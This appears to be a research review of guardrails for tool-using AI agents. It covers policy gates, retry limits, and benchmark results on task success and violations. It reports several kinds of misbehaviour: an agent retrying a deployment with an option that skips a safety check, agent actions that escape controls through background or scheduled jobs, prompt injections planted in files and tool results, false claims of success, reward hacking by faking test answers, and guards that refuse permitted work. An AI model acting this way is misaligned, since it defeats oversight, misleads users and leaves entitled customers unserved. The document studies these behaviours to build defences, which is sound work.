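Sun and colleagues trained Tri-Guard, a 9-billion-parameter model, on verdicts and explanations written by GPT-5.4. They tested it with four agents, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives averages for attacks planted in tool results.

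| Guard model in TRIAD | Attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 41.5% |
| Same model without the training | 5.4% | 26.5% |
| Tri-Guard | 7.8% | 72.7% |

The untrained guard stopped slightly more attacks, but it often refused the whole task when the agent only needed to revise its plan. Training helped mainly by teaching the guard when to choose "update". The gain in completed tasks also depends on the agent. GPT-5.1 completed 70.4% of these tasks without a guard and 72.8% with one, although successful attacks fell from 27.4% to 11.4%.

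The two research teams got different results for ToolSafe, the system that contains TS-Flow. Mou and colleagues found that it preserved or increased task completion, but when Sun and colleagues ran it with the Kimi 2.5 agent, completion fell from 57.7% to 10.1%. The teams used different agents and changed parts of the benchmark, and each found that its own system worked best. Both sets of results support feedback that helps the agent return to the user's task, but they don't settle which system does this better.

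### When refusing is dangerous

All these designs assume that the agent can safely do nothing while it reconsiders. That is usually true of a refund, but not of a car approaching an obstacle. The assumption can also fail in office work. If the flight agent has already cancelled the old flight and a gate then blocks the new booking, the passenger has no seat.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail that substitutes a safe action. It estimates how close the system will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

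$$V = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $\ell$ is the margin before failure, such as the money left in a budget. Each possible course of action $\pi$ has a smallest margin that ever occurs, and $V$ is the largest of these. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable. The guardrail makes the same estimate for the agent's proposed action. If the margin stays positive, the action runs. Otherwise, the guardrail runs its own alternative.

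In one test, a shopping agent had to bring a $469.89 cart below $50 by removing at most five items. An agent using Llama-3.1-8B removed several cheap items and finished at $118.98, while the guardrail planned ahead and finished at $40.94. Across eight starting carts, the guardrail succeeded with seven and the Llama agent with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, so a capable model may not need special training for this task.

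In a driving simulation, the researchers tested the predictive guardrail on three Llama agents and compared it with a guardrail that could only stop the simulation. The stop-only guardrail had the fewest crashes, but only because it ended the simulation before crashes happened. The agents reached their destination no more often than they did without it. Adding a separately trained recovery policy barely helped, because the monitor checked only one step ahead and often intervened too late. The predictive guardrail, which learned detection and recovery together, produced the highest success rate with all three agents.

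Pandya and colleagues trained their guardrail in simulators that reported when a failure occurred, but few companies have a simulator of their customers or office systems. The flight agent could use a simpler, fixed fallback, such as holding the old seat until the new booking succeeds.

### How many retries to allow

An agent that receives feedback after every block also needs a limit on retries. Claude Code's auto mode uses a deny-and-continue approach and brings in a human only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. The retry limit is meant to stop an agent that keeps trying to get around checks like this, and the limit of twenty presumably catches one that mixes blocked calls with permitted ones.

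Anthropic says that a false block typically makes the agent retry only once, but it gives no figure for how often the agent then finds another way to proceed.

The benefit of extra retries seems easy to calculate. If each retry succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of success within $k$ retries is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.3$, three retries would succeed about 66% of the time and ten would succeed 97% of the time.

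Real retries are not independent, partly because some blocked actions are much easier to fix than others. Suppose that half of all denials have a 60% chance of success on each retry and the other half have none. The average chance on the first retry is still 30%, but only 47% of denials are fixed within three retries, and more retries can never raise that above 50%. In LeanGuard's records, 21% of denials had no legitimate fix because the action was already done or never allowed.

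Agents also repeat blocked calls. At a rule-based gate, an identical retry will fail unless the facts have changed, yet LeanGuard's agents made failed identical retries after 22% to 30% of denials. A failed attempt can make repetition more likely. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment by Gumaan with very small models, in which a record of the failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. Removing the record and starting again led to the most repeats, while adding a description of the failure removed about three-quarters of the effect.

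TRIAD's records show that retries become less effective. Of 1,885 "update" verdicts, 93.4% led to "proceed" or "refuse" after one revision. After a second, 2.5% remained unresolved, about six times the 0.4% expected if the second revision had resolved plans at the same rate as the first. The plans that needed a second revision were harder to fix. Edits in SWE-agent's editor were also less likely to succeed after a rejection.

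Retries also give a harmful action more chances to pass a guard model. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's test. If an agent tried three versions of such an action and the verdicts were independent, at least one version would get through about 43% of the time. The verdicts are probably correlated, so the true figure may be lower, but a generous retry limit still adds risk. A rule-based gate does not have this problem as long as its rule covers every version of the action.

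The retry limit should depend on the reason for the block. Two or three retries are reasonable for a wrong argument or a missing step. If the customer's approval is missing, the agent should ask for it before trying again. If the policy never allows the action, retrying is pointless, so the agent should tell the customer or pass the case to a person at once.

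## Do guardrails raise task success or only reduce violations?

Suppose the airline installs a gate and forbidden cancellations fall from 200 a month to five. The agent may now refuse those requests and serve everyone else as before. Or it may give up after the first block and turn away customers who were entitled to a cancellation. Violations fall by the same amount either way, so the airline needs other figures to know whether the agent handles more requests correctly.

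### What a fair test should count

Studies often report violations as a share of the calls that ran, and a guardrail can lower that share just by making the agent do less. If an agent goes from 100 calls with 50 violations to ten calls with one, its violation rate falls from 50% to 10%, but its permitted calls fall from 50 to nine. A fair test gives the agent the same tasks equally often with and without the guardrail, and reports five figures:

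- attempted violations, which show whether the agent's own behaviour has changed
- executed violations
- legitimate actions, meaning the permitted calls that ran, along with any false blocks
- benign task success
- consistency, meaning how reliably the agent solves the same task again

Evaluations need to report false blocks and task success separately because an agent can recover from a false block or fail without one. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both for six guardrails on simulated household robots. No guardrail was best on all three of protection, usability and speed.

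The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, which *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, introduced. It is the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of $k$ separate runs. If the agent runs each task $n$ times and solves task $t$ in $c_t$ of them, the estimate is the average over all tasks $T$ of

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\binom{c_t}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

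A task solved in four of five runs counts as 0.8 towards pass^1, 0.6 towards pass^2 and 0 towards pass^5. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks scores 50% on both pass^1 and pass^5. An agent that solves each task half of the time also scores 50% on pass^1, but only about 3% on pass^5. An airline would much rather have the first agent, because it can send the other half of the tasks to people.

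### NOMOS on airline and retail tasks

Yu and colleagues tested the gates that NOMOS compiled from τ²-bench's written policies, using Gemma 4 26B as the agent. They ran the 50 airline tasks five times and the 114 retail tasks four times, both with and without the gates. Each condition therefore had 250 airline runs and 456 retail runs, so the raw counts are comparable. The table covers calls to tools that change the database. The researchers used a separate set of hand-written rules to identify which of these calls were violations, because scoring the gates by their own rules would have been circular.

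| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that ran | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Compliant calls | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Calls the gate refused | – | 226 | – | 208 |

With the gate, the agent still attempted roughly as many forbidden airline calls as before, so it had not become more careful. The gate refused nearly all of those calls.

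On retail tasks, violations fell by 148 and compliant calls rose by 119, so the agent seems to have replaced most of its forbidden calls with permitted ones. That makes sense because 84% of the refusals were for a missing confirmation, which the agent can fix by asking the customer. On airline tasks, violations fell by 231, but compliant calls did not replace them. About 23% of those refusals were for cancellations that the policy did not allow at all. Another 61% were for missing confirmations, and it is less clear why these did not lead to compliant calls. Some customers may have wanted something that another rule forbade, or the agent may have given up, as it did when it transferred a customer after a failed booking.

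These counts depend heavily on how one reads the policy. Yu and colleagues' rules require a new "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail. Adding the gate then cuts compliant airline calls roughly in half, from about 223 to 113, and raises compliant retail calls only from about 528 to 551. The policy's wording supports the stricter reading, but the choice between them is a matter of judgement. Yu and colleagues also used a language model to check 160 of the calls, and its judgements matched their rules' results only about half of the time. Most of the disagreements were about confirmation.

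Task success changed in only one of the two domains:

| | No gate | Gate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | +8.4 (−1.2 to +18.0) |
| Airline, pass^3 | 23.0% | 37.0% | +14.0 (+2.6 to +25.4) |
| Airline, pass^5 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 (−2.0 to +26.0) |
| Retail, pass^1 | 52.4% | 50.2% | −2.2 (−7.9 to +3.5) |
| Retail, pass^4 | 24.6% | 22.8% | −1.8 (−9.6 to +6.1) |

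The airline gain is statistically significant for two, three and four runs, but not for one or five. The gate seems to have helped mainly with tasks that the agent had solved on some runs but not others.

### Why airline success rose and retail success did not

τ²-bench does not score compliance directly. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, records policy compliance separately and gives it no weight in the score. A violation therefore lowers the score only if it spoils the final database or what the agent tells the customer.

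Yu and colleagues argue that this explains the contrast. If the airline agent cancels a fare that the customer may not cancel, the database is wrong and the task fails, so blocking the call can turn a failure into a pass. In retail, a typical violation is making a second change after the customer said "yes" only once. The customer wanted that change, so the database ends up right and the run passes. Their counts fit this explanation. Without the gate, the agent committed 234 violations in airline and 188 in retail, but only 17 passing airline runs contained a violation, compared with 52 in retail.

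Another reason is that many airline tasks reward an agent for changing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench but only 6.0% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that five of the 115 retail tasks reward changing nothing. Blocking changes can therefore raise the airline score substantially by itself, but it can hardly raise the retail score.

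The effect is clearest in Yu and colleagues' second airline test, which used Llama 3.3 70B. The gate raised the agent's pass^1 from 22.8% to 46.8%, a larger gain than Gemma's. But the agent's calls fell from 413 to 28, with violations falling from 359 to 2 and compliant calls from 54 to 26. Since 28 calls can involve at most 28 runs, at least 89 of the 117 runs that passed with the gate made no change to the database.

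Those passes have some value, because without the gate the agent often made a forbidden change. They show restraint but provide little evidence about whether customers who were entitled to a change received one. A do-nothing agent would be a useful baseline. If it also scored about 38% on the newer tasks, it would nearly match Gemma without a gate and easily beat Llama without one. Both gated agents would still beat it by roughly nine points.

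Yu and colleagues also report "safe completion", which counts a run only if it passes without a violation. It rose from 32.4% to 47.6% on airline tasks and from 41.0% to 47.8% on retail tasks. But if one "yes" from the customer can cover several changes, the retail starting figure is 47.1%, and the gain nearly disappears. The gate's benefit in retail is therefore almost entirely that it asks the customer more often, which a shop may well want but which does not increase the number of orders handled correctly.

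### Agents that seldom break the rules

A gate can't raise task success much if the agent rarely fails by breaking rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested one gate, compiled from the airline policy, on two Qwen agents. The gate raised the 235-billion-parameter agent's pass^1 from 39% to 54%. It made no difference for the 35-billion-parameter agent, which rarely violated the policy. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), hand-written gates raised the older GPT-4o-mini's score on the same domain from 29.6% to 42.0%. Many of that model's failures had been forbidden changes that produced no error message.

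Zhang and colleagues also tested project work in which the agent must carry out each step once, and only after the steps it depends on. With the 235-billion-parameter agent and no step-by-step reasoning, success was 38% when the agent had only the conversation and 55% when it also saw an accurate checklist. Success rose to 84% when the harness supplied instructions based on what the checklist implied for each request, and to 98% when a gate also blocked wrong steps. With reasoning switched on, adding the gate no longer gave significantly better results than the instructions alone.

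A high score behind a gate can also reflect the gate more than the agent. In this test, a trivial program that tried every step the user mentioned and kept no memory of what it had done scored 99% behind the same kind of gate.

On another benchmark, PM-Bench, enforcing the gate's decisions lowered the smaller agent's score below what it achieved with the conversation alone. PM-Bench requires the agent to recognise from ordinary text when a task has become due, and the gate relied on a model to make that judgement.

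### LeanGuard's effect on task success

LeanGuard and NOMOS were tested on different revisions of τ²-bench, so their success rates should not be compared directly. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) recommends comparing results only within one release.

Sankar and colleagues compared bare denials with feedback on five Qwen models and also ran the same models without a guard. The table gives the average success rates.

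| | No guard | Bare denial | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |

With bare denials, all five models did worse, and the overall loss is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). With feedback, the remaining loss of 1.8 points could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect of feedback varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model to a loss of 6.5 points for the largest, although much of that loss probably reflects differences between single runs.

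Overall success did not change significantly, but there was a fairly clear drop in retail, where success fell by 7.9 points even with feedback. Sankar and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 4-billion-parameter model on 100 tasks, using four runs per task, and its retail success fell by 11.9 points. One possible cause is a rule that lets the agent modify each order only once. This rule is stricter than the benchmark's policy and accounted for 158 of the blocked calls.

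LeanGuard also had few failures to prevent. Without a guard, the researchers found 33 executed calls that broke the Lean policy, in 28 of 1,390 runs. Even if all 28 runs had failed and LeanGuard had made them succeed, overall success would have risen by only two percentage points. The count excludes missing confirmations, which the researchers could not check afterwards, but those often do not affect the score.

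Two other guardrails did not raise success on the same tasks. ToolSafe left success at 71.6% and reduced the runs with an executed violation from 28 to 22. Progent, which has a language model write a set of permissions for each task, lowered success to 66.9%, and runs with an executed violation rose to 36. Neither change in violations is statistically significant. LeanGuard had no runs with an executed violation, but this was guaranteed because the same Lean rules both blocked the calls and defined the violations.

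### A read-only agent on DTap

On DTap, the benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard greatly reduced successful attacks but made the agents much less useful. The attack success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% when the user's own request was malicious, and from 22.3% to 3.8% when the attack was hidden in other content. Success on benign tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

The main reason is that Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read records but not to change them. The cost therefore depended on what each kind of work required:

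| Domain | Benign success, no guard | Benign success, LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% |

The agents lost no task success in telecom because the tasks there rarely required any change, even though the success rate of malicious requests fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Guardrails that stop a travel agent from booking anything would make it useless.

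Agents solved 1,918 benign cases only without LeanGuard. In 992 of these, all medical, LeanGuard refused to register the patient, so most later steps failed too. Another 810 needed a change, such as a booking or a trade, that nobody had authorised. Only 103 failed first because LeanGuard could not interpret a call or lacked some data. Almost all of these failures therefore came from the permissions the researchers chose rather than the method of checking them. If legitimate bookings had been permitted, the agents would have done better on benign tasks, but some attacks might also have succeeded. Sankar and colleagues therefore describe the zero attack rates in domains such as travel and finance as an upper limit on protection.

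### Correcting mistakes that break no rule

The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* check for missing parameters, skipped tools and pointless calls. These mistakes often make the task fail whether or not a rule forbids them, so the guardrails have a much more direct way to raise success than a policy gate does.

Naik and colleagues tested the effect of guardrails on single scenarios with Claude Opus 4.5 in the LlamaIndex framework. With guardrails, the agent passed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without them (19.9%). The guardrails wrongly blocked two of the 429 scenarios it had passed (0.5%). The net gain is 28 scenarios out of 580, or 4.8 percentage points.

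The guardrails also did better than safety instructions added to the agent's prompt for all six models. The table shows the gain in points over an agent with neither, for the four models with published figures.

| Model | Instructions in the prompt | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

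DeepSeek-V3.2 got most of the benefit from the instructions alone, perhaps because it often chose the wrong tool and the instructions told it how to choose. The instructions made almost no difference for the other three models.

These results call for caution, partly because seven of the eight researchers work at Vectara, which sells one of the three agent-building platforms they tested. The guardrails ran in LlamaIndex, though, so the results don't directly promote Vectara's product. A more serious problem is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios and reference answers, powered the guardrails and judged the results. The guardrails may therefore favor the same tool calls that the judge marks correct, an advantage they would not have with real customers. They also need three model calls before each step, and the 0.5% comes from one model in one framework.

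### The cost of blocking attacks on a bank

A guardrail can raise task success under attack and lower it when there is no attack. Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using Gemma 4 26B as both the agent and the model that wrote Progent's permissions.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
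| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Without an attack, NOMOS lowered the task completion rate by 8.3 percentage points and Progent lowered it by 16.7. These figures come from only 16 tasks, each run three times. The agent completed 38 of the 48 runs with no defence, 34 with NOMOS and 30 with Progent. Progent's drop is statistically significant, but NOMOS's drop and the difference between the two systems are not. Part of the drop with NOMOS is probably due to chance, since only two of its refusals in these runs stopped a legitimate payment.

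Both of those refusals came from a request to pay a bill stored in a file. The request does not name the recipient, so the account number appears only in the file. Under attack, the file contains the attacker's account number instead. Because Progent derives its permissions from the request, it let through three payments to the attacker on this task. NOMOS has a fixed rule that the agent may pay only people the user has named or paid before. The rule stops payments to the attacker, but it also stops the agent from paying the real bill.

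The comparison may make NOMOS look better than it is. Yu and colleagues work for the company that developed it. AgentDojo has no written policy, so they wrote one and revised it after a clause about confirmation blocked legitimate tasks. They also cite results from Progent's developers, who found that automatically written permissions lowered task success across AgentDojo by only about three points. A stronger model might have written better permissions than Gemma did.

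NOMOS lowered task success more where agents often have to act on something they have just read. Without an attack, success fell from 75.0% to 70.0% on travel tasks, from 87.5% to 65.0% on office tasks and from 90.5% to 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. A Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague has posted. The agent must then open a link that the user never typed, but a rule that allows only addresses named by the user blocks that link just as it would block an attacker's.

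### When enforcement raises task success

The formula for the value of a second look, $\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$, also applies to guardrails. Here $a$ is the share of runs that succeed without the guardrail, $r$ is the share of otherwise failing runs that it rescues, and $h$ is the share of otherwise successful runs that it causes to fail.

In *GuardianAgentBench*, $a$ was 74%, $r$ was 19.9% and $h$ was 0.5%, which gives the gain of 4.8 points. On the Slack tasks, $a$ was 90.5%, so rescuing every failing run would have added only 9.5 points. The guardrail instead lowered success by 76 points, so it must have spoiled at least 84% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

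For a policy gate, $r$ can be high only if the violation itself ruins the task and the agent still has a permitted route to the right result, such as a different call, an extra question to the customer or a polite refusal. The agent also has to take that route, which is why feedback matters. $h$ is high when the customer needs the blocked action and there is no alternative, or when the rule is wrong.

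Stronger agents have less to gain because they break fewer rules and $a$ is already high. Most of the evidence for policy gates comes from small or older models, so the airline gains with Gemma and Llama probably overstate what a current leading model would gain. A gate can still be worth having because it prevents violations, especially those that would do lasting damage.

For the flight agent, blocking a cancellation after the 24-hour limit should raise success, because the cancellation would leave the booking in the wrong state and the agent can still explain the rule to the customer. Requiring a separate "yes" for each of two changes protects the customer's consent but will rarely affect whether the booking ends up right. A rule that the agent may email only addresses the customer has typed would stop some attacks. But if the customer asked the agent to notify a hotel of a late arrival,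 and the hotel's address was only in the booking, the agent would have no permitted way to do it.

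## Where do errors go when a guardrail blocks them?

When a gate blocks the email to the hotel, the agent continues its run. If it asks the customer to contact the hotel directly, the block does little harm. But it might also drop the rest of the request, send the message through a command-line program that no gate inspects, or tell the customer that the hotel has been informed. These last three outcomes are shifted errors, in which the guardrail stops one error and another failure follows elsewhere in the run. A list of blocked calls can't show what the agent did after the block.

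### Abandoned work

An agent that runs into a guardrail may give up on work it is still allowed to do. *AgentGuard*, whose 15 guardrails came from 461 recorded failures of coding agents, measured how often this happens. Each guardrail states when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. For example, when a test exposes a bug, the agent must not change the test to make it pass unless the task asks for that. It should fix the code and run the test again. AgentGuard only adds these rules to the agent's input and never intercepts tool calls, so it cannot block an agent from breaking them.

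Its developers ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 new tasks, three times with the guardrails and three times without. Each task mixed legitimate steps with one planted problem, as in the recorded failures.

| Outcome, out of 300 runs | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action, such as an unrequested change | 207 | 80 |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 75 | 188 |
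| All feasible legitimate work completed | 147 | 126 |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned without need | 0 | 58 |
| No errors of any kind | 65 | 105 |

Three reviewers also judged what the guardrails had changed in each run. The guardrails prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, but 29 of those runs also lost legitimate work. Another 26 lost legitimate work with no gain in safety, for a total of 55 of 300 runs (18%). The number of runs that completed all their legitimate work fell by only 21, which could be chance (p = 0.20). This drop is smaller than 55 probably because some of those runs would have fallen short anyway or because other runs improved. The reviewers could see which runs had the guardrails, and every run used the same software project.

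Each guardrail already named a safe alternative, so naming one is evidently not always enough to keep an agent working. It may matter more whether the agent can eventually get the blocked action approved. *TACT-Bench* (2026) examined this in 1,242 benign runs with a defence called Policy-Guard, which blocked 374 calls, including 322 that were authorised. Policy-Guard later allowed 175 of the authorised calls, once the agent had completed a step such as asking for confirmation. It never approved the other 147, which came from 101 runs, and 100 of those runs failed. Overall, 174 benign runs failed with Policy-Guard and 91 failed with no defence, so a few of the 100 would have failed anyway.

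To prevent this, a block message should separate the forbidden step from the work that remains. In the lamp example, it could say that the shop can't refund to PayPal but that the return may still go ahead. A completion check can then compare the request with what the agent did and send the agent back to finish anything missing. If the agent has no permitted way to finish, a person should take over, as happens in *GuardianAgentBench* when the retries run out. Handing over to a person works only if it happens rarely, because frequent requests lead to approval fatigue.

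### Actions the guardrail never sees

An agent can also reach the blocked result by a path that the guardrail does not cover. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure which actions a control actually checks. It works in four steps:

1. It analyses the control's source code and predicts which of 15 paths the control can check.
2. It installs the control and confirms that it denies an action its policy forbids. Without this step, a control that had failed to start would look like one that the agent had bypassed.
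3. It runs 15 scripted actions, including tool calls, file writes, network connections and attempts to read credentials.
4. It compares the control's log with a record from a sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles files, programs and network traffic. An action that took effect without any decision from the control counts as bypassed.

Toyoda and colleagues tested eight arrangements of controls. One, which combined checks in the harness with a gateway in front of the tool servers, checked all seven tool calls in the script, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. The gateway gave the policy more detail about some calls but covered no additional actions, because the harness already checked the same calls.

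ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, checked seven of the eight actions that the harness and gateway had missed, but none of the tool calls. Between them, the two arrangements covered 14 of the 15 actions, although nobody tested them together. The exception was a network message of a type that ActPlane does not monitor.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude from their analysis of the designs that five of the 15 paths escape every control outside the kernel. For example, an agent can schedule a job to run later, or leave a program running in the background after its tool call ends. The scripted actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of this conclusion rests on analysis rather than tests. Guardscope also can't show how often an agent would take an unchecked path after a block, because no language model chose the actions. Anthropic's case of the agent that retried a deployment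 without its safety check suggests this does happen.

A guardrail that blocks one tool call can cause later calls to run unchecked. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports this fault in AttriGuard, a defence against planted instructions. AttriGuard tests whether the agent would still make the same call if outside text had less influence on it. In the version studied, some blocks caused the next group of tool calls to skip this test. Of 168 sensitive calls, such as payments, 18 ran unchecked for this reason. Fifteen of those did what the user had authorised, but two carried out the unauthorised action. A small patch fixed the fault. Ahad and colleagues noticed it only after the experiment and make no claim about other versions, but it is a good reason to test what happens after a block as well as the block itself.

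The remedy is to put controls at different layers. A check in the harness can take into account which tool the agent is using and for what purpose, while a kernel control can detect a program that the agent has started outside its tools. If the agent doesn't need open network access, a filter can remove that path entirely. In the guardscope tests, a filter stopped both direct connections in the script. Narrow access tokens help on the paths that remain, as the PocketOS case showed.

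### Harm in the reply

A gate on tool calls can't stop an attack carried out entirely in the agent's replies. Sankar and colleagues counted such attacks separately in their tests of LeanGuard on DTap. In these customer-service and travel cases, an attacker might get the agent to misstate a company's policy or ask a customer for card details under a false pretext. The attacks succeeded in 188 of 459 runs (41.0%) without a guard and in 130 of 430 (30.2%) with LeanGuard.

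These results show harm that was outside the gate's reach from the start. Because the rate fell, they are not evidence that blocked attacks move into the reply. It is unclear why the rate fell. LeanGuard may have blocked a lookup that the harmful reply depended on. More runs also ended without a score when LeanGuard was on, which may have changed the mix of scored cases.

Across all the DTap domains, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard. It allowed no changes to records in those runs, and in 158 of them it allowed no calls at all. The medical cases are the clearest example. When the user made the malicious request directly, attacks that needed a tool call, such as ordering excessive tests, never succeeded with LeanGuard. Manipulated diagnoses still succeeded in 25.5% of runs, and so did advice that ignored a patient's allergy in 26.4%, though such bad advice may be worse for a patient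 than an unnecessary test.

Blocks can more plausibly shift an error into the reply when the agent has to explain what happened. If a gate stops a refund, the agent may still tell the customer that the money is on its way. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, with failures such as refused permissions, missing attachments and crashed programs. The models saw the failure and wrote the reply, and a person judged whether the reply falsely claimed success.

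| Instructions to the model | Replies with a false claim of success | Useful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose failures and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| Report status, evidence, limitation and next action in separate fields | 0.8% | 98.8% |

Most of the false claims came from prompts that put pressure on the model. Among the first three models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the false-claim rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers and close to zero when the prompt was neutral or merely urgent. A customer who asks "Has my refund gone through, yes or no?" might get a worse answer than one who asks what happened. The tasks also differed between kinds of prompt, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Zhu and colleagues didn't include any successful tool calls, so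 we can't tell from their test whether the structured report makes models too cautious about work they have completed.

The structured report adds little enough overhead to use after any block. The harness can make it more reliable by filling in the status field from its own log, so that the agent can't report a refund that never ran. Catching attacks on the content of the reply requires a separate check of the text. Liu and colleagues' guard on OpenClaw's final replies showed that such checks are imperfect too.

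### Violations the agent keeps attempting

The NOMOS airline test showed that blocking an action doesn't necessarily make an agent less likely to try it again. A company that counts only executed violations would miss this.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tried to measure attempted and completed violations separately. The rules of their simulated bank forbade transfers over $1,000 and splitting a larger sum into several transfers. They gave two open models the same requests in three conditions: without tools, with tools and a block on forbidden transfers, and with tools and no block.

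Llama 3.1 70B never advised breaking the rules when it had no tools, but it often broke them when it did. On requests that required some arithmetic, it attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases with the block on and completed them in 41% with the block off. The researchers conclude from this gap that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions.

The figures don't support that conclusion, because they come from different conditions. The block stopped every forbidden transfer it was designed to detect when it was on, and none when it was off. The 41% is therefore not what got past a guardrail, and the difference between the two figures is not the share that a guardrail stopped. The size of that difference is also odd, because the researchers had removed the randomness from the model's output, so the same request should have led to the same first call in both conditions.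 In their own example, the agent proposed one transfer of $2,000 with the block on and two of $1,000 with it off, so something else about the two conditions must have differed.

The 82% figure shows that an agent can attempt violations in most runs while the record of completed violations stays at zero. It is weak evidence of how often a current agent would do so, because Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, the requests were designed to provoke violations, and the model's rate ranged from 12% to 85% depending on how the researchers framed the request.

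A rule that checks only the size of each transfer would allow both $1,000 payments in the split transfer. To catch them, the gate has to add up transfers to the same account over some period, which requires a record of earlier actions, such as LeanGuard's journal.

Recording blocked attempts is also useful because a sudden rise may mean that a new model handles a rule badly, that the rule is wrong or that someone is attacking the agent. If attempts stay frequent, the company should look for other ways the agent could reach the same result before relying on the gate, because the agent will probably propose the action wherever it can.

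### Passing the check without doing the task

Many harnesses don't let a coding agent finish until its code passes a set of tests. The agent can pass these tests without doing what the user wanted, much as a tool call can be valid but wrong.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification already required. In a database, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping results separately, and the hidden tests used both in one query.

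Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests but often scored much lower on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the harness searched for better solutions. Gaps were larger for larger programs and weaker models. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features did not work together.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", a term too strong for most of it because it usually means exploiting a flaw in how work is scored. By their own count, deliberate exploits were rare, and features that failed in combination were far more common. An agent that finds the combinations too hard will show the same gap as one that games the tests. In one deliberate exploit, an agent replaced a compiler with stored answers to the visible tests, which scored 97% on those tests and 0% on the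 hidden ones. The search had already produced a genuine compiler but discarded it because its visible score was lower.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides better evidence that a check can itself cause the problem. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail, and were told not to cheat on the tests. Some agents also read a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 of the 68 that read this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that didn't. The comparison isn't perfect, because the agents that didn't read the sentence also believed they were part of a team. Still, combining a test that correct code couldn't pass with a promise to accept code that passed appears to have pushed many agents towards breaking the rule.

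When agents shared their work, rejecting a cheating solution did not always stop the cheat from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheating solutions, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the team's record went on to cheat. In another experiment, one cheating agent led 61 of 80 others to cheat when nobody warned them, but only 2 cheated after two warnings from honest agents. A harness should therefore keep rejected solutions out of other agents' view, or at least add a clear warning.

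Agents also need an honest way to respond to a check they can't pass. Claude Opus 5.5 found one without help in all 84 cases where it saw that another agent's cheat had been accepted, reporting the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. A harness can make this easier by accepting "this test appears to be wrong" as a valid way to end a task and sending the report to a person.

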